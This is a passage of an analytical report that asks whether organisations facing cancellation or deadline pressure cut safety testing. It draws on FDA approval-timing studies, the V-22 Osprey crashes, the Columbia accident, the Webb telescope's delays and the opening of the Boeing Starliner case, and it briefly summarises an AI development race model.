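In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with other approved drugs. Carpenter published corrected figures after the FDA pointed out errors in the data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind), compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs, up from 3% in the original paper. These percentages represent only about 13 and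 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could noticeably change the comparison.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) extended the work. It found that the approval rate for priority drugs was eight times as high in the sixth month of review as in the fourth, and fell steeply after the deadline. This peak did not exist before the 1992 law. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush left less time for discussions late in the review, including those about how to warn doctors and patients of a drug's risks.

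The result may not hold up. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in defending its approvals, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

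Even if threatened projects do tend to release early, the threat to their funding may explain little of it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, without any formal quota or financial reason. Drugs approved in these surges were followed by more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. December surges accounted for about 20% of approvals, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). People apparently hurry to finish work before a holiday even when nobody's job or budget depends on it. The team on a threatened project may release just before a budget vote for similar reasons.

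### Debt, product recalls and injuries at work

Research on company finances is closer to threatened cancellation, because a company that can't pay its debts may cease to exist. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to have a product recall, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Poor management might cause both debt and faulty products, so the researchers also studied two events outside the companies' control that cut cash flow across whole industries. They also found that companies with more debt due at the start of the 2008 financial crisis had more recalls.

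Workers may be at greater risk too. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with debt and when a company's cash flow unexpectedly fell, and dropped when cash flow unexpectedly rose. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke a condition of a loan, which typically lets the lender demand early repayment. This is fairly close to a threat of cancellation, since the lender gains power over the company's future and can press it to cut costs.

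But a company under financial strain may neglect safety because it can't afford it, not because it is gambling. A manager might cancel a machine inspection because the company can't pay for it this month. A manager who is gambling could pay for the inspection but skips it to save time or to avoid learning something unwelcome. Extra cash would help the first manager but might not change what the second does. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries fell when cash flow rose, which fits the explanation that some companies couldn't afford safety.

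Strong demand can also make work more dangerous. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used changes in world metal prices to study US mines. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose, probably because an hour spent on safety loses a mine more revenue when its ore is worth more. Events that gave mines more cash without making each hour of production more valuable reduced injuries. A troubled project therefore needs to be compared with thriving projects as well as quiet ones, because a team with eager customers may cut tests just as readily.

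### When the fear of failure makes people careful

In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers' risk-taking depends on what they focus on. In their model, managers who focus on a target they have not reached take more risk to catch up. Those who focus on the point at which the organisation would fail take less risk the closer they are to it, because even a small loss could make the organisation fail. A company in the same financial position could therefore become bolder or more cautious, depending on its managers' focus.

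Wei-Ru Chen and Kent Miller tested a version of this idea on US manufacturers in *Situational and Institutional Determinants of Firms' R&D Search Intensity* (2007). Companies generally spent more on research and development, relative to their size, when their performance fell below their targets, but less as bankruptcy came closer. Spending less is cautious if research is a gamble on an uncertain product. But research budgets also pay for testing, so cutting them does not necessarily make products safer.

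Whether caution helps an organization survive depends on what happens if its managers do nothing. A company near bankruptcy can often last longer by saving cash and avoiding new ventures, and a distressed bank can do the same by reducing its debts. In the release model, however, waiting gives the team a 40% chance of survival and releasing gives it 80%, so even a team that cares only about survival would release. If the funder has only expressed doubts, and an accident would certainly end the project, the same team would wait. We therefore expect early releases to be most common where the threatened cancellation has a date and a demonstration could prevent it.

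### How the pressure from a race differs

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of risky AI development in which the pressure to cut safety comes from rivals rather than from threatened cancellation. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus s, because precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

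The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. *Enmity*, e, is 0 if a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the other team must choose a safety level slightly below s − d, and winning would be worth roughly that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The other team therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than d/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

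In the race model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety because it would win anyway, but in the cancellation model it may still release early. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would reduce the pressure in a race, but it would not help a team whose parent company plans to close it in the spring. A funder's promise to keep paying until the tests are finished would help that team, though the team might still rush if it had a rival close behind.

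## The V-22 Osprey: flight tests cut while the program was in jeopardy

The V-22 Osprey is a US military aircraft with a large rotor on each wing tip. It takes off and lands like a helicopter, with the rotors pointing up. In flight, the rotors tilt forward and it flies like a propeller plane, which gives it more speed and range than a helicopter. The Marine Corps wanted it to carry 24 troops at a time and replace helicopters from the 1960s. Bell and Boeing developed it together.

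V-22 managers cut planned tests of a known hazard that later killed 19 Marines. The program had survived a serious attempt to cancel it. It is much harder to show that managers cut the tests because they feared another attempt.

### Cheney's attempt to cancel it

The V-22 first flew in March 1989. A month later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that he could not justify the cost of an aircraft for "a very narrow mission" that helicopters could perform, according to the Congressional Research Service report *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom, 2005). He stopped requesting money for it, but Congress kept funding development. Prototypes crashed in 1991 and 1992, and the second crash killed all seven people on board. In October 1992 the Navy, which ran the program for the Marines, ordered development to continue anyway.

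The threat then faded. In its budget for 1996, the Defense Department raised its planned spending on the V-22 from $6.6 billion, which included no production, to $52.9 billion. These figures come from the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four outside experts whom a later defense secretary appointed in December 2000. In April 1997 the department approved the first small batches of production aircraft. A defense review that May cut the planned total from 523 aircraft to 458 but recommended buying them sooner.

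So there is no sign that anyone with the power to end the program was trying to do so when managers began cutting tests. Cheney's earlier attempt could still have influenced the managers. The panel noted in 2001 that many key staff had worked on the V-22 for more than ten years, so they were there when Cheney tried to end it. People who have been through one attempt may well expect another, but no document from the time shows that this affected the tests.

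### Vortex ring state

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends quickly with little forward speed, it sinks into the air it has just pushed down. Air then circulates around the rotor instead of flowing through it, and the rotor loses lift. This condition is called *vortex ring state*, and any helicopter can enter it. Adding power, the natural response to dropping too fast, makes the loss of lift worse. To recover, the pilot has to gain forward speed and fly into undisturbed air.

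For a helicopter close to the ground, the result is often a hard landing. In the V-22, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, which is worse because the aircraft then rolls towards the weaker side. The panel explained that a turn could set this off, since the V-22 turns at low speed by tilting its two rotors in opposite directions. If the pilot or the automatic controls tried to level the aircraft, the roll could get worse.

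In 1995 the program's safety staff recorded loss of lift as a remote but potentially catastrophic risk, but did not mention the roll. They chose pilot training as the precaution. The flight manual limited descents to 800 feet a minute (about 9 miles an hour) at speeds below 40 knots (46 miles an hour), the same limit Navy flight instructors already taught helicopter students.

### How the test program shrank

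Flight testing of the production design began in February 1997 and fell behind schedule immediately. Modifications and unplanned maintenance took time, and the team found it needed tests that were not in the plan. Managers repeatedly restructured the test program. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described the results in *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defense secretary dated February 20.

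One set of tests covered the aircraft's flying qualities under its flight control system, including tests for vortex ring state. Managers cut this set from 103 test conditions to 49, and pilots flew only 33 of those, just under a third of the original plan. The 16 they did not fly were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft. Managers also postponed the tests meant to find which combinations of height and speed pilots should avoid. They proposed using simulators more, although the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that could follow a fast descent.

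The V-22 next had to pass an operational evaluation, in which military crews fly realistic missions to find out whether the aircraft is fit for service. Managers asked for 21 waivers before it began in October 1999. Eleven were for serious deficiencies that development tests had found, and nine were for requirements that the aircraft could not yet meet, such as flying in icing conditions. The last was for poor reliability and too many false alarms. Although 40 serious deficiencies were still open, Navy inspectors recommended going ahead if the Navy approved a plan to fix some of them.

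GAO also listed requirements that officials had relaxed before the evaluation. The table shows these with the test cuts.

| | Earlier plan | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flying-qualities test conditions | 103 | 49 planned, 33 flown |
| Main questions about effectiveness for the evaluation to answer | 7 | 4 |
| Short take-off distance on land | 500 feet | 3,000 feet |
| Individual oxygen stations on board | 7 | 4 |

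Some of these changes were more dangerous than others. A longer take-off run, for example, limits where the Marines can use the aircraft but doesn't make a descent less safe. One requirement, reliability, became harder to meet. The program manager told the panel that a 1999 change in how evaluators measured it had raised the standard by about 30%, long after engineers had finished the design.

The decision to stop testing fast descents has a fairly ordinary explanation, and managers could have made it even if nobody had ever tried to cancel the program. According to the panel, test pilots flew ten test points below 40 knots, all above 10,000 feet for safety. In seven of them they exceeded the descent limit of 800 feet a minute, reaching 1,600 feet a minute at 40 knots. The operational test team then assured the Navy's aircraft command that it could work within the limit, and the command chose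 not to explore further. The Pentagon's director of testing later observed that other military helicopter programs had also left this area unexamined and relied on general restrictions.

### The penalty for failing a test

The strongest evidence that the threat of cancellation mattered comes from GAO's work on weapons programs in general. GAO found that testing took place in a "penalty environment". A program that failed a test might look less attractive and become vulnerable to funding cuts, so managers had an incentive to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results. Auditors of software projects described the same reluctance to report bad news. The panel similarly wrote that Pentagon testing had largely become "a report card for possible program cutbacks or cancellations". As a result, engineers did too little testing aimed at learning how a design behaved.

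A manager in this position may be better off not knowing about a fault. Finding it early saves the government money, because engineers can fix the design before factories build more aircraft. But the manager has to report the failure now, perhaps just before a budget decision, while the savings come years later, when a successor may be in charge.

However, both criticisms are about how the Defense Department treated its programs generally. GAO attributed the V-22's own test cuts to cost and schedule and did not mention a fear of cancellation. A late and expensive program is easier to cancel, but managers with a tight budget and no fear of cancellation might have cut the same tests.

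The V-22's budget was tight. The panel found that the Navy had an unwritten policy of removing reserves from development budgets, and that getting more money through the normal process took two years. If a test aircraft needed unexpected repairs, managers had to take the time and money from something else. They were also under pressure to deliver the V-22 because the Marines' old helicopters were getting more expensive to maintain.

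At a May 2001 hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *V-22 Osprey Program* (2001), Representative Gene Taylor of Mississippi asked whether the contractors had performed worse because Congress and the Marines had promised to stick with the V-22 no matter what. The panel's chairman, retired Marine general John Dailey, said that he could not judge this, but that the program showed signs of underfunding throughout its existence. The program could have been both too secure and underfunded, since Congress can protect a program from cancellation for years without giving it enough money for tests.

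### The crashes of April and December 2000

On the night of April 8, 2000, two V-22s approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, during the operational evaluation. The lead pilot began the descent late, with a tailwind, and came down faster than normal. The second pilot had trouble staying in position and was soon descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute at 40 knots. The second aircraft went out of control about 300 feet above the ground and crashed upside down, killing all 19 Marines on board.

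Marine Corps investigators concluded that the descent had most likely caused vortex ring state, a stall of the rotor blades, or both. They also blamed poor coordination and awareness in the lead aircraft. Bolkcom quotes them as saying that the main cause was not unique to tiltrotors.

The pilot had descended at more than twice the rate in the manual's warning, so more testing might not have prevented the crash. But it could have shown pilots how dangerous fast descents were. The Navy's operational testers, whose report GAO quotes, wrote that the manual did not warn pilots adequately because development testing of fast descents was incomplete. The panel found that a wording mistake had also weakened the warning. It appeared under "settling with power", which in the Navy means a different and less violent problem. The engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army, which uses that term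 for vortex ring state, the condition the Navy calls "power settling".

The missing tests probably contributed to the crash by leaving pilots unaware that the aircraft could suddenly roll over. It is less clear whether the cut from 103 test conditions to 49 contributed, because GAO did not list the descent rates for the conditions that managers removed, and the team had separately decided to stop its fast descents. At the House hearing, the widow of co-pilot Brooks Gruber objected that he had risked his life for "a program that has been rushed".

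Evaluation flights resumed in June. On December 11, another V-22 crashed near Jacksonville, North Carolina, during a night training flight, killing all four Marines on board. An electrical wire had rubbed against a thin hydraulic line inside one of the engine housings until the line failed. The pilots then followed the manual and reset the flight controls several times. Because of a software fault, the resets made the aircraft speed up and slow down violently, and the pilots lost control.

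Boeing had not tested the software with this kind of hydraulic failure. In 1996 engineers had checked such cases only by analysis. This was a serious gap, but the panel did not report that anyone had planned the test and then cut it. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the threat of cancellation led managers to drop safety steps. The team had also had a warning in February 2000, when a similar line failed just after take-off. The pilot landed safely without having time to reset the controls, and the aircraft went back into service after mechanics replaced the line.

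### The falsified maintenance records

By late December 2000 the program was in danger. The Marine Corps had grounded every Osprey, the panel was about to begin its review, and Cheney was about to become vice president. In January the secretary of the Navy received an anonymous letter accusing the commander of the V-22 training squadron, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Leberman, of having maintenance records falsified. CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* reported that Leberman was secretly recorded telling his staff that they needed to lie or manipulate the data because "this program is in jeopardy".

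The tape is the most direct evidence in the case because it records an officer giving the threat as his reason at the time, unaware that outsiders would hear him. But he was talking about records of how many aircraft were ready to fly. The tape cannot explain the decisions about flight tests, because other people had made them well before the second crash put the program in danger.

The Pentagon's inspector general investigated for six months, conducting 700 interviews and examining more than 219,000 emails. According to CBS News, he found that the falsification had played no part in either crash and had lasted from December 20, 2000, to January 11, 2001, rather than the two years the letter had alleged. Leberman had felt pressure from his superiors, but the inspector general found no evidence that any senior officer had ordered or suggested the lies. A few other officers had known about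 the lies and done nothing.

Leberman said he had not compromised safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officer Defends Osprey Orders*. The aircraft were on the ground for the whole period the inspector general identified, so the false figures could not have put an unsafe Osprey in the air then, but they could have misled the officials deciding whether to build hundreds more. The Marine Corps charged eight officers, and Bolkcom reports that three Marines were found guilty of misconduct.

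### The delayed production decision and the missing tests

The Navy had planned to decide in December 2000 whether to begin full-rate production. In November the Pentagon's director of testing, whose office was independent of the program, reported that the aircraft was too unreliable to be suitable for service. After the December crash, the Marine Corps asked for a delay. At another hearing in May 2001, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program* (2002), Senator Carl Levin asked how the program had come within a couple of weeks of approval with so many safety problems unsolved.

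The panel recommended keeping the V-22 but building as few as possible while engineers tested and redesigned it. It also recommended keeping the savings in the program and holding a safety review before each stage of the return to flight. The Pentagon followed much of this advice and took the production decision away from the Navy. Engineers planned up to 120 fixes, including redesigns of the hydraulics and software, and the Navy planned to store 19 finished aircraft until it could modify them.

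Pilots also flew the missing descent tests. After the April crash, they entered vortex ring state seven times, at descent rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet a minute, before the December grounding interrupted testing. Lewis reported in the magazine Flight International that when testing resumed, pilots confirmed that the limit of 800 feet a minute was safe. At speeds of 30 to 40 knots, the roll began only at descent rates of 2,500 to 4,000 feet a minute. In one test at 16 knots, the aircraft entered vortex ring state at 2,000 feet a minute, and the pilot recovered by tilting the rotors forward.

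The old limit had therefore left a wide margin, and test pilots could fly beyond it at a safe height. Congress went on funding the V-22 after two fatal crashes, a scandal and a long delay. If managers feared that a few bad results from descent tests would end the program, they were probably too pessimistic.

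## Two NASA programs on probation: the space station and the Webb telescope

The threat to the V-22 had faded before managers cut its tests, but two programs at NASA, the US space agency, made important decisions while Congress and the White House openly doubted them. To win back their trust, managers of the International Space Station promised to launch one module by a fixed date. That deadline also put pressure on the space shuttle program, which carried the station's parts. NASA kept flying shuttles after a warning about falling foam, and in 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia, which broke up, killing all seven astronauts on board. A 2011 proposal would have canceled the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA responded with a plan that needed more time and money, and it delayed the launch again in 2018 after finding faults.

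### The promise to launch Node 2

By 2001 the space station was over budget and behind schedule. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA and the station program were "on probation" and had to prove that they could meet schedules and budgets. To do so, they planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the station, on February 19, 2004. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for enlarging the station later.

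The threat was therefore to the station's future growth, not the part already in orbit. Employees were unsure how far the threat extended. One told the Board they did not understand why the date was so critical, and asked, "did that mean the end of NASA?"

To save money, a task force had recommended limiting shuttle flights to the station to four a year. When managers rearranged the schedule, the Node 2 flight happened to fall on February 19. Everyone thought this date was achievable, and managers assumed they could get a later one if they needed it. Sean O'Keefe then became head of NASA. He had come from the White House budget office, where he had proposed the station's new management plan, and employees associated the date with him. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Employees found this funny because they didn't believe NASA could meet the date, but it also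 showed them how much headquarters cared about it.

The shuttle program soon fell behind. In mid-2002, technical problems grounded the fleet. One of the four shuttles was about to spend 17 months in maintenance, and Columbia could not fly to the station until engineers modified it. To meet the date, NASA would have to launch ten flights in less than 16 months, including four in the last five months. The Board compared this workload to the one just before the 1986 Challenger accident. The station's parts also had to go up in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight could hold up all the later ones.

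In December 2002, the shuttle and station managers showed O'Keefe how they were recovering lost time. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center would work through the holidays, and NASA was hiring a third shift. The station program had already cut the scope of Node 2's tests and was doing more tasks at once, and its managers listed cutting the tests further as an option. The shuttle program had reduced its requirements for structural inspections. Managers thought that even with these measures, Node 2 would most likely launch between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but they kept the February target.

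The slides from this briefing are better evidence than anything in the V-22 case. Managers made them before the Columbia accident and presented the reduced testing as a way to protect the launch date. However, these cuts had nothing to do with the foam that destroyed the shuttle.

### The foam warning on flight STS-112

The shuttle's large fuel tank had a coat of insulating foam. On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after the launch of flight STS-112, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off near the front struts that held the shuttle to the tank. It hit one of the booster rockets and tore the booster's insulation.

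NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly. This classification was a release gate, because NASA's rules required someone to resolve an anomaly, or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. NASA had classified all three earlier known losses from the same spot this way. This time, senior shuttle managers assigned the tank's engineers an "action", a less serious label, to find the cause and propose a fix. The answer was due on December 5, although NASA planned to launch the next flight, STS-113, on November 10. Managers later postponed the deadline until after the Columbia flight that followed STS-113.

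Managers discussed the foam at the readiness review for STS-113 on October 31. The head of the tank project argued that foam had never seriously endangered a shuttle in 112 flights, and wrongly said that the foam's design in that area had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam on a given flight. The Board later found that it had shed foam on about 10% of flights. At that rate, the chance that it would shed foam again within ten flights was about 65%. The managers accepted the risk and signed the launch papers.

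Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, for a science mission that did not involve the station. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same spot hit its left wing. People at NASA made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided not to get them. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, had attended the October review. She now wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Ham was also preparing the next station flight, and the Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart.

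### How much the deadline mattered

Several of NASA's top managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date. Employees of both programs disagreed, and some had worried that safety might suffer. The Board sided with the employees. The employees were speaking after the accident, but the slides and the screensaver support their account, as does a lapse in training. Seven of the flight controllers for Columbia's last mission lacked current certifications, and the Board concluded that schedule pressure had made managers either willing to delay recertification or too busy to notice it was overdue.

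It is less certain that the deadline changed the decision about the foam. The Board wrote that pressure from headquarters "unquestionably affected Columbia", but its formal finding was only that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one after STS-112. Managers had another reason to launch STS-113 quickly. It was due to bring home a station crew who would exceed their agreed limit of 180 days in orbit if the flight was delayed past early December.

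NASA had also tolerated falling foam for two decades. The shuttle's original design rules forbade it, yet technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981. Foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had photographs. In 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and the commander later said that a thick metal plate underneath may have prevented a burn-through. In 1992, managers launched a flight before closing the foam anomaly from the previous one, and a few months later they called tile damage from foam an "accepted flight risk". This normalization of deviance, as such gradual acceptance is known, began long before the station was on probation.

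Even if NASA had classified the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly, Columbia might still have flown. After a bad case of foam loss in 1997, NASA flew nine missions with the anomaly still open while engineers tried fixes, and it closed the anomaly once losses returned to their usual level. But because NASA gave the STS-112 loss a weaker label, program rules did not require Columbia's readiness review to discuss the unsolved problem, and the documents from that review contain no such discussion.

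Most plausibly, managers already thought foam was harmless, and the deadline gave them a reason not to look again. The shuttle program also had little capacity for extra work. Its budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had repeatedly taken money from that budget to cover the station's overruns. Shuttle crews bore much of the risk of the effort to end the station's probation on time.

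### The attempt to cancel Webb

Webb is an infrared telescope with a mirror 6.5 metres across and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. It had to unfold itself in space and work about a million miles from Earth. Astronauts had fixed the Hubble Space Telescope's faulty optics in 1993, but they would not be able to reach Webb.

In 2009 NASA planned to launch Webb in June 2014 at a total cost of $4.96 billion, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012). Costs kept rising, and in 2010 Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, asked for an outside review. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) praised the engineering but found that the project could never have met its budget or launch date. Managers stayed within each year's budget by postponing work, which typically made that work two to three times as expensive. The project had given its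 costs the worst rating, red, in seven of nine quarterly reports. In an example of the deaf effect, NASA's leaders took the red ratings as a sign that a contractor was spending too much and did not realise that the whole estimate was wrong.

The panel thought NASA could launch the Webb telescope in September 2015 at the earliest, for about $6.5 billion. It recommended a budget with an 80% chance of being enough and a 25% reserve every year.

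It also supported *less* testing. A separate assessment team had concluded that NASA could shorten a series of tests in a giant cold chamber from 167 days to 90. NASA would then be slightly less sure before launch how well the telescope would perform, but the team expected no loss of scientific ability. Like the test cuts for Node 2, this cut saved time, but Webb's reviewers had examined which tests the telescope needed, while the station's managers were trying to recover days before a fixed date.

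In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee (2011) recommended giving Webb no money for the next year. It cited the panel's findings and argued that Congress had to "establish clear consequences for failing to meet budget and schedule expectations". The committee voted down Representative Adam Schiff's proposal to restore $200 million, according to *Schiff Amendment to Provide FY 2012 Funding for James Webb Space Telescope* (2011) from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Because an honest review had given the project's opponents their best argument, managers elsewhere at NASA could easily have concluded that they should avoid such reviews, much as managers of weapons programs learned to put off difficult tests.

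NASA's new plan nevertheless raised the total cost to $8.835 billion, 78% above the 2009 figure, and delayed the launch by 52 months to October 2018. It included 13 months of funded schedule reserve. NASA estimated a 66% chance of meeting both the cost and the launch date. This made the plan less cautious than the panel had advised, even though its launch date was three years later than the panel's earliest.

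In November Congress agreed to keep Webb going. The final bill gave it $529.6 million for the year, AIP's FYI reported, although the administration had originally requested only $373.7 million. Congress found the extra money partly by trimming the requests for other science programs. It also put Webb, like the station, on a kind of probation, capping development costs at $8 billion and requiring GAO to audit the project every year. AIP's FYI reproduced these conditions in *FY 2012 NASA Appropriations Bill Signed Into Law* (2011).

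This episode counts only a little against the claim that threatened teams release early, because in 2011 NASA had no telescope it could launch. Even a year later, NASA still had to do about half of the development work on the spacecraft and 83% of the work of joining the mirrors to the instruments and testing them together. Managers could have promised an unrealistically early date, as they had before, but they could not have saved the project by skipping the final tests.

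### The faults of 2018

The reserve lasted for several years. It stood at 14 months in late 2012, but GAO warned that only seven would probably be left for the last three of the five main rounds of assembly and testing, when projects tend to find problems. Restarting the three-month cold test could use up all the spare time for that round. GAO (2014) reported that the project still had 14 months in early 2014, and later that year GAO reported 11 months on its most urgent chain of tasks. The project used up the rest in 2017, and GAO (2018) reported that NASA had moved the launch to between March and June 2019.

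The temptation to take shortcuts should have been strongest at this point, because the telescope was nearly complete and NASA had no spare time. In March 2018 NASA announced another delay and then appointed a review board led by Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. NASA (2018) contains the board's report and NASA's replies.

The reviewers described several small mistakes that had caused long delays. Workers at Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, had cleaned valves in the propulsion system with an unsuitable solvent because nobody had checked with the manufacturer. A technician had wired a test incorrectly, which sent too much voltage into some sensors. An inspector should have caught the error but took the technician's word that the wiring was right. On the covers of the sunshield, workers had tightened the lock nuts only until they were level with the ends of the bolts, so that the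 bolts would not snag the delicate membrane. This stopped the nuts from locking, and engineers found loose hardware inside the spacecraft after a test that simulated the noise of a launch.

Webb's staff were also under pressure. About 70% of the remaining work was scheduled for six or seven days a week, and there was no spare time before the telescope had to leave for the launch site. Months of overtime had hurt morale and performance. Summaries for NASA's senior leaders could make the problems look milder than they were, a familiar form of filtered reporting. The board's main worry about the schedule was that the project would drop some checks to regain time.

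The board therefore told NASA to put the success of the mission ahead of cost and schedule. It recommended launching in March 2021, 29 months later than planned in 2011. The loose fasteners accounted for about seven months of the delay, judging by the board's estimates with and without them. At the project's recent average spending of $34.7 million a month, the whole delay would cost about $1 billion. The board put the chance of being ready by March 23, 2021, at 80%, and NASA set the launch for March 30. NASA also agreed to search the telescope for other hidden faults and to recognise and reward workers who stopped a task because something seemed wrong.

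The Space Review, an online magazine, pointed out that the launch had slipped by nearly two and a half years within nine months. The total cost rose to $9.66 billion. *Much-Delayed James Webb Space Telescope Gets Delayed Yet Again* (2018), an article on SpacePolicyOnline, reported that development would now cost $8.8 billion, which exceeded the 2011 limit, so Congress would have to authorise the project again. Young (2018) also told Congress that the new date left no allowance for further mistakes that might each delay the launch by several months. Congress let the project continue. Webb launched on December 25, 2021, almost nine months after the date NASA had set in 2018, and it unfolded and worked as planned.

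### Why NASA waited for Webb

The two programs differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to pick out a single cause.

| | Space station and shuttle | Webb telescope |
|---|---|---|
| What was under threat | Later growth of the station | The whole project |
| Main condition for support | Node 2 launch on February 19, 2004 | Development cost below $8 billion |
| Schedule reserve | None by December 2002 | 13 months in 2011, none by early 2018 |
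| Time to next launch under the threat | Weeks or months | About seven years in 2011 |
| Warning signs | Foam loss on flights that landed safely | Damaged or loose parts on the ground |
| Response | Reduced some tests and kept flying | Delayed the launch |

Schedule reserve explains part of the difference. From 2011 to 2017, Webb's engineers could fix a problem without asking for a new launch date. The station and shuttle managers had no such margin by the end of 2002, when any technical problem that delayed a flight could also delay Node 2. But reserve doesn't explain what NASA did in 2018, because Webb had none left by then and NASA had to choose between keeping the launch date and completing the checks.

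A movable date seems to have mattered more, although it's not obvious why only Webb's date could move. Nothing technical tied Node 2 to February 19. The Board called the date an artificial requirement, and the managers' own forecast already showed that they would probably miss it. Webb's October 2018 date was also a promise to Congress, and missing it meant breaking the spending limit too. But NASA had used the Node 2 date as the proof that it could manage the station, so asking for another month would have looked like failing the probation. For Webb, an outside board took responsibility for recommending a delay, which probably made it easier for NASA's leaders to accept one.

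Concern for the project alone could also explain why the Webb team finished the tests. Webb had one launch and no chance of repair, so a failure would have ruined the project. But the shuttle and station managers also had a lot to lose. The Columbia accident grounded the shuttles for more than two years, and Node 2 did not reach orbit until October 2007. If the managers had believed that foam could destroy a shuttle, the deadline itself would have been a reason to stop and fix the problem.

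In the release model described earlier, a team that cares only about its own project waits if an accident seems more likely than cancellation. Webb's managers had good evidence that launching too soon was dangerous, because they had seen parts come loose. They also had little reason to expect cancellation by 2018, when most of the telescope existed and the head of NASA was calling it a top priority. Shuttle managers were in the opposite situation. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had put the chance of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. Each safe landing made even that estimate seem high, and stopping to solve the foam problem would almost certainly have made them miss the Node 2 date.

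NASA had also changed by 2018. The Board had recommended a technical authority independent of the people responsible for cost and schedule, and Webb had an engineer in a similar role. Memories of Columbia may have made managers more willing to accept a delay, whatever they thought Congress would do. NASA had already lost a crew after ignoring a warning, so its caution with Webb is weak evidence of how an organisation without that experience would behave.

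## Boeing Starliner: a crewed flight with the program's future at stake

More than twenty years after Columbia, NASA launched two astronauts in a capsule with unsolved thruster problems. Five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner shut down as it approached the space station in June 2024, and for a while nobody could fully control the capsule. The crew docked safely, and NASA later brought the capsule home empty. Investigators found that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two working spacecraft. The case is a less clear example of threatened cancellation because accounts of the investigation describe a general worry about Starliner's future but don't name anyone who had threatened to end the program.

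### Two providers at a fixed price

After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, NASA depended on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft and paid up to $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview by NASA's inspector general. In 2014 NASA hired two American companies to carry its crews, Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion. It wanted two different spacecraft so that it could still fly crews if a delay or an accident grounded one of them, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains.

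Both contracts had fixed prices, so most of the cost of a delay fell on the company. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA pays the contractor's costs, including those caused by delays, plus a fee. NASA was buying a service from companies that owned their vehicles, and it looked less closely at the designs than it did with its own spacecraft.

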